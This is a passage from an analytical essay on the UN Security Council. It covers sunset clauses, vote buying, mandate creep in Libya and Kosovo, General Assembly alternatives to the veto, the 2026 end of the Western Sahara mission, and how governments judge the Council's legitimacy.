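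The usual remedy is a sunset clause, which ends the measure on a set date unless the Council votes to renew it. In May 2000 the Council imposed a twelve-month arms embargo on Ethiopia and Eritrea, which were at war. The two countries made peace that December, and the embargo lapsed the following May without anyone having to persuade all five permanent members to lift it. Resolution 1422 also had a time limit. The Council renewed it in 2003, but the United States gave up seeking a second renewal in 2004 because it lacked support.

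A sunset clause is useful even where nobody threatens a veto. The Council's 1991 arms embargo on Yugoslavia had no end date, and it left the government of Bosnia badly outgunned when war broke out there. In June 1993 a draft resolution to exempt that government failed with six votes in favor and nine abstentions, three short of the nine votes it needed. If the embargo had been due to expire, its supporters would have needed nine votes to keep it.

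The disadvantage of requiring renewal is that it gives the target's protectors repeated chances to use an ordinary veto. In August 2023 thirteen members voted to renew sanctions connected with Mali, whose military rulers had brought in Russian mercenaries. Russia vetoed the renewal and the sanctions ended. Still, it's generally better to risk ending measures too early than too late, because those who want to keep coercing a country should have to show they still have good reason.

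The Council could reduce both risks by writing into the original resolution that the measure continues until nine members notify the Secretary-General that they want it to end. No permanent member could then prolong the measure alone, and none could end it alone. The permanent members would have to accept this limit in advance, of course, and they have generally preferred to keep control. (The 2015 resolution on Iran's nuclear programme used an automatic mechanism for the opposite purpose, to let a single state bring sanctions back.)

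### Paid and pressured votes

Nine votes for a resolution are weaker evidence of approval if some were bought. Lockwood (2013) explains in *International Vote Buying* that states may lawfully offer one another material benefits for votes in international institutions, and do so fairly routinely. Within a country, the same conduct would be bribery or election fraud. A Council resolution that passes with bought votes is therefore as binding as any other.

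Kuziemko and Werker (2006), in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, looked for signs of such payments in aid records. They compared the American aid each developing country received while on the Council with what it received at other times between 1946 and 2001, allowing for worldwide yearly changes and regional trends. On average, a country's aid rose by 59 per cent when it had a seat.

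That average is rather imprecise, but the differences between years are more revealing. Kuziemko and Werker divided the years into three groups by how many New York Times articles mentioned both the United Nations and the Security Council. Council members received essentially no extra aid in the quietest years, but their aid rose by nearly 170 per cent in the busiest. Countries begin campaigning for seats years in advance and cannot know whether their term will coincide with a war, so differences in which countries win seats are unlikely to explain the gap.

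A seat might also attract aid innocently, by drawing attention to a poor country's needs, or countries might win seats when their international standing is already rising. The timing counts against both explanations. Aid was no higher than usual in the year before a country's election, rose in the election year, peaked in the second year of the term and soon fell back. If donors had been responding to needs they had just learned about, aid would probably not have fallen so quickly.

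Kuziemko and Werker also report 8 per cent more aid from UN agencies, but this average is too uncertain to distinguish from no effect. The increase is clear only in the busiest years, when it is 53 per cent. It seems to come mainly from UNICEF, the UN's children's fund, over which the United States has long had great influence.

These results show that somebody thought the votes were worth paying for, but they don't show how the members voted. For *Bilateral or Multilateral?* (2021), Dreher, Lang and colleagues therefore collected the votes on 2,530 proposed resolutions from 1946 to 2015. They found that elected members received extra money only if they supported American positions. Friendly governments received it as American aid, and less friendly ones as loans from the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, where American voters were less likely to notice their government's influence.

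The pattern also depends on politics in Washington, which has no bearing on whether a resolution is a good one. Foncillas, Kersting and Kilby (2026), in *Dirty Work and the Domestic Politics of Aid*, found that supportive allies received more American aid only when the US government was not divided between the parties. Supportive countries that were not allies received more World Bank lending only when the US government was divided.

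Even this does not prove that money changed votes, because the United States may reward governments that would have agreed with it anyway. A paid vote can also support a just measure. Dreher and colleagues give the example of Paraguay, whose American aid nearly doubled when it joined the Council in 1968. That year it voted for sanctions on the white-minority government of Southern Rhodesia, although its own dictator had used similar tactics. The Council adopted the sanctions unanimously, and the case for them did not depend on Paraguay's motives.

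The campaign for Resolution 678, which authorized the war against Iraq, is unusually well documented because Baker wrote about it. He wanted a vote by the end of November 1990 because Yemen, which opposed the resolution, was due to take over the Council's presidency in December. He met ministers or leaders from every Council member, and says the process included "threatening, and occasionally buying votes" (Baker (1995), in *All Necessary Means*). On 22 November he warned Yemen's president, Ali Abdullah Saleh, that his country risked losing $70 million a year in American aid. Saleh replied that the crisis would pass like a summer storm, and then publicly rejected the resolution.

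A week later twelve members voted in favour, Cuba and Yemen voted against and China abstained, according to the UN voting record for *Security Council resolution 678 (1990)*. In *Eventually There Can Only Be an Arab Solution*, an interview with Yemen's ambassador, Abdallah al-Ashtal, Paul (1991) cites an American official's remark that this would be "the most expensive vote you'll ever take". The United States did cut Yemen's aid, but Yemen lost more when about 900,000 of its citizens had to leave Saudi Arabia. That was not a punishment for the vote. By Baker's account, hundreds of thousands had already gone home by the time he visited.

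It is hard to tell whether the pressure decided the result. Shortly before the vote, the Los Angeles Times (1990) counted at least seven members ready to support force, two short of the nine needed. Twelve eventually voted in favour, so at least four of them would have had to vote differently for the resolution to fail. Al-Ashtal conceded that many countries had voted as they wished, but he could not imagine some of them supporting a war outside UN command without pressure. Offers of money can also fail. Kuziemko and Werker mention reports that the United States promised elected members rich rewards for supporting the 2003 invasion of Iraq, but it still did not get a resolution.

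The bought votes cast little doubt on the case for freeing Kuwait, because Iraq had clearly occupied it. They cast more doubt on the Council's judgment that war would be necessary if Iraq did not leave by 15 January, because members disagreed about that. Malaysia wanted to give sanctions more time but voted for the resolution after Baker had hinted that its relations with the United States were at stake.

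A government may also be paid not to use its veto. According to a congressman whom Dreher and colleagues quote, the American government unblocked a $140 million World Bank loan to China immediately after the vote. Weston (1991), in *Security Council Resolution 678 and Persian Gulf Decision Making*, suggests that if the pressure on China made its abstention involuntary, the resolution may have lacked the "concurring votes" that Article 27 requires and so have been illegal. This argument is not very convincing, because a government that accepts a favour in return for abstaining has still chosen to abstain. But the favour makes the abstention poor evidence of what China thought about the war.

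Eldar (2008), in *Vote-Trading in International Institutions*, argues that the available evidence does not justify measures against vote trading. Trading lets a state give way on a question it cares little about and get help on one that matters more to it. Parliaments work this way, and there is no need to object if Council members do the same when they decide where to hold a conference. But a vote to authorize an attack on a country is supposed to rest on a judgment that the country is dangerous. Trading such votes may satisfy both members, but it gives the target state no reason to accept the result, just as defendants would have no reason to accept verdicts that two jurors had traded.

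### What an approval is worth as evidence

An invented calculation shows how these faults affect what people can learn from the Council's decisions. Suppose that governments bring the Council 1,000 allegations of a serious threat and that 300 are true, so the chance that any one of them is true is 0.3. The Council approves action in 60 per cent of the real cases and 10 per cent of the false ones. That makes 180 real cases and 70 false ones, and the chance that an approved allegation is true is

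(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.72.

The Council refuses the other 750, of which 120 are real, so the chance that a refused allegation is true is 0.16.

Now suppose that permanent members start using vetoes to protect their friends, and the Council approves only 20 per cent of true allegations and 3 per cent of false ones. It approves far fewer allegations, but an approved one still has a 0.74 probability of being true. The probability that a refused allegation is true rises to 0.26, not much below the 0.3 that people started with. The best support for the defenders' reply is that self-interested vetoes make refusals much less informative but leave approvals about as informative as before.

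| Illustrative case | Real threats approved | False ones approved | Chance the threat is real after approval | Chance after refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few self-interested vetoes | 60% | 10% | 0.72 | 0.16 |
| Many self-interested vetoes | 20% | 3% | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| The five want the target to fail | 60% | 40% | 0.39 | 0.22 |

The result depends on vetoes blocking true and false allegations in roughly equal proportion. If vetoes cut the approval rate for true allegations to 20 per cent but left the rate for false ones at 10 per cent, an approved allegation would have only a 0.46 chance of being true. This could happen if states with powerful friends were also the most likely to be guilty. But people usually know whether a target has such friends. If it has none, the relevant figure is how often the Council approves false charges against states that nobody will defend.

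Approval is the weakest evidence against a target when the permanent members all want it to fail, as they might if it were catching up with them in AI. If 30 per cent of allegations are true, and the members approve 60 per cent of the true ones and 40 per cent of the false ones, an approved allegation has only a 39 per cent chance of being true. From outside, the lack of a veto looks like consensus, but it is reassuring only if some permanent member had a reason to cast one.

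Bought votes probably have a similar effect, because a government with a convincing case has less need to pay for support. Even in the best of these cases, the chance that the threat is real is 0.72, so more than a quarter of the approved allegations are false. Those odds could easily justify sending inspectors, who would do little harm to an innocent country, but they are a poor basis for bombing a country unless the threat is so grave that waiting for better evidence would be worse.

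### Mandates that grow after the vote

Members may also vote for one operation and get another. Baker originally wanted Resolution 678 to authorize "all necessary means, including the use of force", but an adviser told him that "all necessary means" was enough to wage war. Baker then told the Malaysian minister that the resolution would not mention force. Al-Ashtal called the result a blanket authorization and said that some people placed it under "Article 41-and-a-half", somewhere between sanctions and a military operation under UN command.

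Vague wording in a resolution attracts votes because each government can read its own limits into it, but it also gives wide discretion to the states doing the fighting. In 1991 the coalition acting under Resolution 678 stopped after freeing Kuwait, but in 2003 the United States and Britain cited the same resolution as part of their legal case for invading Iraq.

White argues that a resolution expresses the will of the Council as a body, and that states carrying it out should not misinterpret that will. He considers the permanent members' misuse of the law, including how they interpret resolutions, a far bigger problem than any misuse by the Council itself. The Council could correct a bad interpretation with a second resolution, but a permanent member leading the operation can veto the correction. The reverse veto therefore allows a permanent member to widen a mandate as well as prolong it.

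The 2011 intervention in Libya is the best-known example. Muammar Gaddafi's forces were advancing on rebel-held Benghazi, and many governments feared a massacre. On 17 March the Council adopted Resolution 1973 by ten votes to none, with Brazil, China, Germany, India and Russia abstaining. The resolution authorized "all necessary measures" to protect civilians under threat of attack, imposed a ban on flights and excluded any foreign occupation force, but set no end date.

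Western aircraft stopped the advance within days. In April the American, British and French leaders wrote that their mandate was not to remove Gaddafi by force, but also that NATO should continue its operations while he was in power. France dropped weapons to the rebels, and NATO kept bombing until 20 October, when it struck Gaddafi's fleeing convoy. Rebels then captured and killed him. By then Russia and China had long been protesting that NATO had exceeded its mandate. They could have vetoed the resolution in March, but once it had passed they could not end the operation without the consent of the three permanent members conducting it.

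NATO's defenders argue that civilians could not be safe while Gaddafi's army was still shelling towns such as Misrata, so protecting them meant defeating him. This is plausible for the strikes around Benghazi and Misrata, but much less so for the attacks that helped rebels take Sirte, Gaddafi's home town, where the civilians most at risk were in the path of the rebels' offensive. A British House of Commons committee concluded in 2016 that a limited intervention to protect civilians had drifted into a policy of regime change, and that the government had failed to see that the original threat was overstated.

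Overthrowing Gaddafi might still have been justified, but not by the Council's vote of 17 March. The ten governments that voted in favour had agreed that civilians were in danger and that force could protect them, but not that Libya would be better off without its government. Several of the Council's fifteen members would probably have voted against a resolution saying so.

Later in 2011 Brazil proposed that the Council monitor more closely how states interpret and carry out its authorizations. Reporting, narrower aims and an expiry date would all help. Each would also make an operation harder to run. For example, an enemy that knows when the permission ends may wait until then. But states that want approval for a larger war can go back to the Council and ask for it.

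Without such limits, a government that would support a small operation has reason to block it because it could grow into a larger one. Russia cited Libya in October 2011 when it and China vetoed a draft resolution on Syria, even though the draft authorized no force. Russia was also an ally of the Syrian government and had reason to protect it, so Libya may have been partly an excuse.

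## Refusal: whether a veto makes action without the Council wrong

A government that fails to get a resolution can usually still impose sanctions lawfully, but using force would be illegal unless it is defending itself or has the target's consent. Whether using force would also be wrong is harder to say, because a permanent member may have cast the veto for reasons unrelated to the merits of the case.

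A refusal could carry moral weight in two ways. It may be evidence that the case for force is poor, though vetoes cast out of self-interest weaken that evidence. Even a government with a good case for force has some reason to hold back, because each government that ignores a refusal makes it easier for the next to do the same.

### Kosovo

In 1998 Yugoslav forces were fighting Albanian separatists in Kosovo, a Serbian province with a large Albanian majority. They killed more than 2,000 people, according to Frederking's *Renegotiating the Liberal Order* (2023), and drove hundreds of thousands from their homes. The Council adopted three resolutions on the crisis that year, which imposed an arms embargo, demanded a ceasefire and a withdrawal, and threatened "additional measures" if Yugoslavia did not comply.

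Because Russia and China would not agree to force, NATO's governments expected them to veto any authorization and never put one to a vote. Peace talks in France failed in March 1999, and NATO began bombing Yugoslavia on 24 March. Since nobody had cast a veto, Russia never had to defend one, and NATO never found out whether nine Council members would have voted for war.

At an emergency meeting that day, Russia's ambassador told the UN Security Council that his country was "profoundly outraged". France replied that Yugoslavia had broken its obligations under the Council's own resolutions. This was true, but the Council had reserved the decision on further measures for itself. Britain claimed that the bombing was legal as an exceptional measure to prevent a humanitarian catastrophe. Kofi Annan said that force may sometimes be legitimate in the pursuit of peace, but that the Council should be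 involved in any decision to use it (United Nations, *Secretary-General Deeply Regrets Yugoslav Rejection of Political Settlement*, 1999).

Two days later the Council voted on a draft by Russia, Belarus and India that demanded an immediate end to the bombing and a return to negotiations. China, Namibia and Russia voted in favour and the other twelve members against, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Rejects Demand for Cessation of Use of Force* (1999). Russia said that the draft's opponents were placing themselves in a "situation of lawlessness". One opponent said that the draft's supporters were placing themselves "outside the international consensus".

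During the 78 days of bombing, Yugoslav forces expelled some 800,000 Albanians from Kosovo, and Human Rights Watch later estimated that NATO's bombs had killed about 500 civilians. In June Yugoslavia agreed to withdraw, and the Council authorized an international force to secure the province, with only China abstaining. Most of the refugees soon returned, and many Serbs and Roma then fled for fear of revenge.

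In 2000 an independent commission co-chaired by the South African judge Richard Goldstone concluded that NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia had been illegal but legitimate. It considered the bombing justified because diplomacy had been exhausted and because the campaign had freed most of Kosovo's people from long oppression. Critics dispute the first reason because the terms offered at the talks in France would have let NATO troops move freely throughout Yugoslavia. The second reason was known only after the campaign, whereas a government deciding whether to defy the Council needs a standard it can apply beforehand.

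### Whether Kosovo is a good precedent

Frederking treats the vote of 26 March as a judgment in NATO's favour. In his account, world order after 1945 rests on two bargains. In the "Charter bargain", states comply with the Council's resolutions, and in return the five permanent members provide security and follow the Charter. In the "hegemonic bargain", the United States promises its allies that it will provide security in liberal ways, including by protecting human rights, and in return they support its leadership. Frederking argues that by refusing to condemn NATO, the Council put the hegemonic bargain ahead of the Charter bargain and implicitly criticized itself for not having authorized force. If so, the Council's members accepted that force can be legitimate without the Council's authorization.

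The twelve-to-three vote is weaker support for this than it appears. Miller (1999), in *Russia's Move To End Strikes Loses*, lists the twelve opponents, and five of them (Britain, Canada, France, the Netherlands and the United States) were NATO members voting on their own war. Without them, the result would have been seven to three, still a clear majority, which included Argentina, Brazil, Gabon and Malaysia, countries with little obvious stake. But some of them may have opposed the draft only because an immediate halt would have left the victims' situation unchanged. Most governments had no vote. In April 2000 the Group of 77, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries, rejected the "so-called 'right' of humanitarian intervention".

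They feared that powerful states would abuse such a right. *Humanitarian Intervention and the Distribution of Sovereignty in International Law* (2008) describes this as the main worry about any humanitarian exception to the ban on force, but also cites the lawyer Ryan Goodman for the opposite view. He argues that leaders who present a war as a rescue may find it harder to fight it for other ends, because their own justification constrains them.

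Russia's invasion of Ukraine gives some support to both sides. When Vladimir Putin announced it in February 2022, he accused Ukraine of genocide and cited NATO's bombing of Belgrade without the Council's approval. But Russia's formal legal claim was self-defence, an exception that hardly anyone proposes to abolish. A determined aggressor will find a pretext whatever the exceptions are. The greater danger is probably that a respectable precedent will encourage a less determined government that would otherwise have held back, and nobody knows how many such governments there are.

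NATO's war over Kosovo may have been justified even if a general rule permitting wars without Council authorization would do more harm than good. The philosopher Joel Feinberg imagined a hiker who breaks into a locked cabin to survive a blizzard. The hiker does the right thing but owes the owner for the damage, and few people would want a law letting hikers enter any cabin when they see fit. The comparison favors NATO, because the hiker only damages property, while NATO's bombing killed civilians. And if NATO also owes compensation, no court or other body could make it pay.

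### Asking the General Assembly

A state that expects a veto could seek approval elsewhere. The oldest alternative is the *Uniting for Peace* resolution, which the General Assembly adopted in November 1950, after the Soviet Union returned to the Council and began vetoing drafts on Korea. If disagreement among the permanent members keeps the Council from acting, any nine Council members, or a majority of all UN members, can call the Assembly into emergency session within 24 hours. The Council's vote to do so is procedural, so no permanent member can veto it. The Assembly can then recommend collective measures by a two-thirds majority. Under the resolution, it may recommend armed force only against a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, not a mere threat to the peace.

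The procedure worked best in 1956. Britain and France, which were about to join Israel's attack on Egypt, vetoed calls for a ceasefire. The Assembly then demanded one and, with Egypt's consent, created the UN's first armed peacekeeping force. Britain and France withdrew, though probably more because of American financial pressure on Britain than because of the Assembly. In March 2022, after Russia had vetoed a draft resolution on its invasion of Ukraine, the Assembly voted 141 to 5 to demand that Russia withdraw, but Russia kept its forces there.

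The main objection is that the Assembly can only recommend. In 1962 the International Court of Justice held that the Assembly has a "secondary" role and may organize peacekeeping at the request or with the consent of the states concerned. *Humanitarian Intervention and the Distribution of Sovereignty in International Law* notes that the Charter article the Court was interpreting does not mention consent. On the Court's reading, though, the Assembly can urge states to do what they may already do lawfully, such as stopping trade or arming the victim of an invasion, but it can't authorize an attack.

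An Assembly vote could still matter morally. If two-thirds of the world's governments, many of which fear intervention themselves, recommended a rescue, it would be hard to argue that the permanent member blocking it spoke for anyone else. But the vote would mean less than its size suggested, because states risk little by recommending a war that others will fight. NATO did not seek an Assembly vote on Kosovo, and the Group of 77's later statement suggests that it might not have won one.

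Since 2022 the Assembly has also debated every veto. allAfrica's *L'Assemblée générale se réunit mardi pour discuter du recours au veto* (2026) explains that Liechtenstein proposed these debates to make permanent members answer publicly to all UN members. Nobody has to request the debate, which is an advantage over Uniting for Peace, but the Assembly does not have to decide anything.

### The end of the mission in Western Sahara

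Morocco has controlled most of Western Sahara, a former Spanish colony, since the 1970s. The Polisario Front is fighting for the territory's independence. In 1991 the Council set up a mission, MINURSO, to monitor a ceasefire and organize a referendum on the territory's future. The referendum never took place, but Gaston writes in *Beyond the Veto* that the monitoring remained important, especially after the ceasefire collapsed in 2020.

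In October 2025 the Council renewed the UN mission for Western Sahara for a year and took a Moroccan plan for self-government under Moroccan sovereignty as the basis for negotiations. Russia abstained. A year later the United States proposed renewing the mission again under a new name and making the Moroccan plan the "only basis" for talks. On 30 October 2026 eleven members voted for the draft and Russia vetoed it. Russia then proposed a simple one-year renewal, which got three votes in favour, with the United States against and eleven members abstaining, as Xinhua's *Security Council fails to renew mandate of UN mission for Western Sahara* (2026) reports. The mandate ran out the next night, and the UN began closing the mission down.

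The Russian delegate called the veto "a life-saving veto, so to speak", saying the American text would have imposed a one-sided solution (quoted in allAfrica's *UN 'Stands Ready' to Keep Supporting Peace Efforts As Minurso Mission Ends* (2026)). But Morocco welcomed the result and the Polisario Front condemned it, according to AP's *UN’s peacekeeping mission in Western Sahara ends after 35 years* (2026). Morocco's royal cabinet declared that the mission's end closed the question at the UN, as The Rio Times' *Morocco Says UN Sahara Mission Ends 31 Oct* (2026) reports. When an existing arrangement needs renewal, a veto can end it, even if the member casting the veto would have liked the arrangement to continue, although people usually think of vetoes as preserving the status quo.

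The Assembly held its debate on 10 and 11 November and scheduled another session for 23 November. The debate brought out information that the vote had concealed. Latvia, which had supported the American draft, explained that its vote did not recognize Moroccan sovereignty or automatically endorse the autonomy plan. According to García (2026), in *La Asamblea General de la ONU deja al descubierto las diferencias*, many delegations worried about the mission's closure, but the Assembly took no new decision on the territory's status in the first session.

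Only Russia faced a debate over a veto. The American vote against the Russian draft would have defeated it even if nine members had voted in favor, but it did not count as a veto because the draft received fewer than nine votes. A permanent member can therefore block a proposal without triggering a debate if enough of its allies abstain to keep the proposal below nine votes.

Gaston argues that the Assembly should go further and use its own authority to preserve functions such as monitoring. It has done similar things before. In 1994 it sent a human rights mission to Guatemala, and in 2016, after Russia and China had vetoed a referral of Syria to the International Criminal Court, it set up a body to collect evidence of crimes in Syria. Those investigators could work from Geneva without Syria's permission, but ceasefire monitors have to be on the ground, and Morocco, which holds most of the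 territory and was glad to see the mission go, has little reason to admit new ones. The Assembly could still appoint a mediator or pay for observers in areas that Morocco does not control, but it cannot make Morocco accept them. It also could not have replaced the Council if the vetoed resolution had authorized force.

### Promises not to use the veto

Appeals to the five permanent members not to use the veto in cases of mass killing became more formal in 2015, when France and Mexico proposed that they voluntarily suspend it in such cases. The same year, a group of smaller states drew up a code of conduct whose signatories promise not to vote against a "credible" draft resolution to prevent or end genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes. More than 120 states have signed the code, including France and Britain, but not China, Russia or the United States.

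The obvious weakness of these pledges is that they don't bind the permanent members that use the veto. When France and Britain signed, neither had cast a veto since 1989. A signatory can also decide for itself that a draft is not credible. And the pledges cover only atrocities, so a permanent member could keep its word and still veto action against a dangerous laboratory or a missile programme.

A pledge would still make a later veto easier to judge. A government that vetoed a rescue after promising not to would have to explain why the case was different, and other states could reasonably discount its veto if the explanation was poor. If all five permanent members made a binding promise and kept it, states would have much less reason to look for alternatives to the Council. Buchanan and Keohane conceded in 2011 that such a promise could undercut their argument for bypassing the Council, though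 they thought the promise very unlikely.

### Review before and after an attack

In *The Preventive Use of Force*, Buchanan and Keohane (2004) proposed a way to authorize preventive attacks when the Council will not. A state that wants to attack must first present its evidence to the Council. If the Council refuses, the state can take its case to a coalition of democracies, which may authorize the attack. An impartial body evaluates what happened afterwards. States would agree to these terms in advance. The scheme is supposed to protect weak countries from unjustified attacks without leaving everyone exposed to dangers that the Council ignores.

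The review after military action is the best part of the proposal, because a government that knows inspectors will search the ruins for the alleged weapons has a reason to check its intelligence first. But the review will deter a powerful state only if a bad finding carries a penalty, such as compensation to the victims, and the state is willing to pay it.

The coalition of democracies is harder to defend. Democracies disagreed about invading Iraq in 2003, with Britain, Spain and Australia on one side and France, Germany and Canada on the other, so a coalition's decision would have depended on its membership and voting rules. Democratic governments are also accountable to their own voters rather than to the people they bomb. By 2011 Buchanan and Keohane had turned against the idea, at least for humanitarian interventions. They expected China and Russia to regard such a coalition as a hostile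 alliance, which could strengthen nationalism in both countries and damage cooperation on other matters. They also noted that one proposed "concert of democracies" would forbid its members to use force against one another, which would give a larger and richer group of states the same kind of immunity that the permanent members have.

*Governing the Preventive Use of Force*, published in 2005 in the same journal as the proposal, made a more basic objection. It holds that a justification for preventive war must show how a state whose aggression is only expected can be morally liable to attack, meaning that it has lost its normal protection against attack. On this view, Buchanan and Keohane never showed this. A careful procedure can make a prediction more reliable, but the state still has done nothing. By the same reasoning, a court could not jail a man for a robbery he was likely to commit,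 however good its evidence.

A defender can reply that dangerous preparations may already be wrong. A man who points a loaded gun at a crowd has lost his claim to be left alone, even if he has not yet decided to fire. This reply is convincing when a government has threatened its neighbours and is acquiring the means to carry out the threat. It is less convincing when the government is merely careless, and it fails when the fear is only that a later government might turn hostile.

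The objection also shows why a refusal should count for more against a preventive attack than against a rescue. A government that is massacring its people has visibly done something to lose its protection, and a veto cannot restore it. In a preventive case, Council members often disagree about whether the target has done anything to lose its protection.

### Consent in advance

The treaties that Buchanan and Keohane preferred in 2011 rely on the target state's consent. Under such a "precommitment regime", an elected government signs a contract with other democracies of its choice, permitting them to intervene on its territory if it loses control to violence or is overthrown by force. The parties register the contract with the UN. If either emergency occurs and the Council does not act, those democracies may intervene without its authorization. A legitimate government can cancel the contract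 at any time, but people who have seized power by force cannot. An elected government that gradually eroded democracy would not trigger an intervention, because outsiders could not judge such cases reliably.

This avoids much of the dispute about legitimacy, because the state's elected government has chosen both the conditions for intervention and who will intervene. Buchanan and Keohane thought it would be most useful in Africa, where between 21 and 31 per cent of the 67 constitutional changes of leadership from 1960 to 2005 were followed within four years by an attempted military coup.

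Cyprus shows how such a contract can go wrong. At independence in 1960, Cyprus signed a treaty that allowed Britain, Greece and Turkey to act to restore its constitutional order. In July 1974, officers backed by the Greek government overthrew the Cypriot president. Turkey invoked the treaty and invaded. The coup collapsed within days, but Turkey then seized more territory, and its troops are still in the north of the island. A guarantor can also fail to intervene. The African Union's founding treaty gives it a right to intervene in member states to stop grave crimes, but when Burundi's government refused a proposed force of 5,000 in 2015, the other African leaders backed down.

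Buchanan and Keohane added a safeguard in case a contract becomes a cover for aggression or repression. The Council could cancel any contract by a vote of nine members, and this vote would be treated as procedural so that no permanent member could veto it. But if the great powers' answer at San Francisco still holds, a guarantor with a permanent seat could keep its own contract in force by vetoing the decision to treat the vote as procedural.

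The larger limitation is that the governments most likely to need stopping will not sign such an agreement. Yugoslavia would never have invited NATO into Kosovo, and a country building something its neighbours fear is unlikely to give them permission to destroy it.

### When a refusal should stop a state

How a resolution failed matters a great deal. In the invented example of 1,000 allegations, the Council approved 180 true ones and 70 false ones when selfish vetoes were few, but only 60 true ones and 21 false ones when they were common. Assume that the difference consists entirely of proposals which had nine votes and which a permanent member then vetoed to protect a friend. That makes 120 true allegations and 49 false ones, so the chance that an allegation blocked in this way is true is

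120 / (120 + 49) ≈ 0.71.

Among the other 750 refused allegations, the chance that an allegation is true is still only 0.16. A government that ignored every refusal would mostly attack the innocent, but one that ignored only selfish vetoes of widely supported proposals would be right about as often as the Council is when it approves action.

The real figure is probably lower, because members can safely vote for a draft that they know someone will veto. Governments also tend to think any veto of their own proposal is selfish. In March 2003 the United States and Britain blamed the threat of a French veto when they gave up seeking a second resolution on Iraq, but they do not seem to have had the nine votes they needed either. A state should not dismiss a refusal as one member's obstruction unless it has asked for a vote and won the support of most other members. NATO did not do this over Kosovo,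 which weakens its case.

Even a selfish veto should stop a state from acting without the Council if the member that cast it might respond with force. In June 1999 Russian troops reached the airport in Kosovo's capital before NATO did, and the British commander there refused an American general's order to block the runway. If he had obeyed and the Russians had resisted, a justified rescue could have led to a much worse war.

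A veto is a weak reason against a rescue when most members support it, outsiders can confirm that the killing has begun, and limited force is likely to stop the killing without drawing in a great power. The intervention Annan imagined in Rwanda would meet these conditions. The rescuers should still accept an outside inquiry and compensate people they wrongly harm, because they have made a decision that the law did not authorize them to make.

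Few preventive attacks could meet the same conditions, because the harm has not begun and outsiders usually cannot confirm that it will. The attacker would need evidence strong enough to persuade governments that do not share its interests, and good reason to think that waiting would remove the last chance to prevent a catastrophe. If it shows the Council that evidence and still cannot persuade nine members, it should not attack.

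## Perceived legitimacy: whether Council approval changes what people accept

Other governments and a country's own voters may accept its use of force without the Council's approval, or reject it despite that approval. How they react is a question of fact, and the answer cannot settle whether the country has a right to act. But it matters to any government that needs allies, bases or votes.

### Why approval might matter

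In *Collective Legitimization as a Political Function of the United Nations*, the political scientist Inis Claude (1966) described the UN as a "dispenser of politically significant approval and disapproval" of states' claims and actions. His term for this function, collective legitimization, gave the subject its name. The term describes something governments want from the UN, but it does not explain why a vote among fifteen governments should influence anyone who already has an opinion.

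Hurd's explanation is that people who believe an institution has a right to be obeyed have a reason to comply even without threats or payment. The Council relies heavily on this belief because it has few ways of forcing states to supply troops or enforce an embargo. The belief also makes any association with the Council valuable. *Legitimacy, Power, and the Symbolic Life of the UN Security Council* (2002) examines three areas in which states compete for symbolic rewards: the agenda, membership and peacekeeping. Without these rewards, the competition for membership would be rather puzzling, since an elected seat lasts two years and carries about 0.2 per cent of the formal voting power. Extra aid may attract poor countries, but rich countries also campaign for seats.

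In 2005 the political scientist Erik Voeten offered an explanation of why Council approval matters that doesn't require anyone to respect the Council. Governments that want to limit American power must agree on which uses of it to resist, because each might choose differently and any that resists alone will suffer for it. Council approval gives them a common standard, which each follows because it expects the others to. They tolerate the wars the Council authorizes and resist those it doesn't. Binder and Heupel, in *The Legitimacy of the UN Security Council* (2015), report that Voeten calls this an "elite pact".

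The two explanations lead to different expectations. If approval works through belief in the Council's authority, governments should think fairly well of the Council, and its approval should lose value when they stop doing so. If it works as an agreed line, they can despise the Council's procedures and still care what it decides. (Thompson's theory, in which approval informs people about an attacker's aims, does not require respect for the procedures either.)

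### What governments do

Hurd thinks nobody can measure how legitimate the Council is, because legitimacy is a belief inside people's heads. States' behaviour gives some clues, such as whether they bring their disputes to the Council and defer to its decisions, but they can also do these things out of fear or self-interest.

Cleveland (2012), in *Storming the Security Council*, studied over 150 cases in which states sent forces abroad and found that requests for international authorization became more common after 1989. Cleveland accepts that the end of the Cold War made requests practical, because a Soviet veto was no longer likely, but argues that the Gulf War then created a norm. Once the United States had asked for authorization in 1990, other governments expected it to ask again, as their reaction showed when it bombed Iraq in 1998 without doing so. But an expectation that a state will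 ask is weaker than a belief that it must accept the answer. In 2003 the United States sought a resolution, failed to get one and invaded Iraq anyway.

The sanctions on Libya are better evidence that the Council depends on being seen as legitimate. In 1992 the Council imposed them to make Libya hand over two men accused of blowing up an American airliner over Lockerbie, in Scotland. The sanctions had no end date, so Britain and the United States could veto any resolution to lift them. Hurd's *The Strategic Use of Liberal Internationalism* (2005) describes how both sides appealed to the same principles, including the presumption of innocence and respect for international organizations, to reach opposite conclusions. In 1998 the Organization of African Unity announced that its members would stop observing the sanctions unless the two powers accepted a trial in a neutral country. That summer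 Britain and the United States agreed to a trial in the Netherlands under Scottish law.

The resolutions were as binding in 1998 as in 1992, but governments had become less willing to obey them. Principle was only part of the reason, because Libya had also courted African governments with money. But the argument about a fair trial gave them a respectable justification, and without it, so many of them probably would not have openly defied the Council.

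Courts can also withhold deference. After the Council put a Saudi national named Kadi on its list of suspected supporters of terrorism, the European Union froze his assets. In 2008 the European Court of Justice annulled the regulation that froze them, because nobody had given Kadi reasons or a chance to be heard. Hurd sees the ruling as a deep challenge to the Council's authority over UN members. The Council later appointed an ombudsperson to review such listings, so the loss of deference seems to have pushed it towards a fairer procedure.

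### What governments say

Binder and Heupel took a more direct approach, counting states' favourable and unfavourable statements about the Council in the General Assembly's annual debate on a report of the Council's work. They read every third debate from 1991 to 2009, seven in all, and coded 1,531 statements. For each speaker in a debate, they counted at most one favourable and one unfavourable statement per subject, so that long speeches would not dominate. Of the statements counted, 73 per cent were unfavourable.

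| Subject of the statement | Favourable | Unfavourable | Favourable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 159 | 229 | 41% |
| Fulfilling its mandate | 129 | 209 | 38% |
| Accountability | 73 | 175 | 29% |
| Staying within its legal powers | 25 | 124 | 17% |
| Participation in decisions | 14 | 212 | 6% |
| Dominance by great powers | 6 | 115 | 5% |
| Treating like cases alike | 2 | 41 | 5% |
| All subjects, including two minor ones | 408 | 1,123 | 27% |

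Almost two-thirds of the unfavourable statements concerned procedure. Great-power dominance, the category that includes the veto, accounted for only a tenth of the criticism, though few speakers spoke well of it. States complained about secrecy twice as often, perhaps partly because the Council can change this without amending the Charter. The count also gives a mild request for better briefings the same weight as a denunciation.

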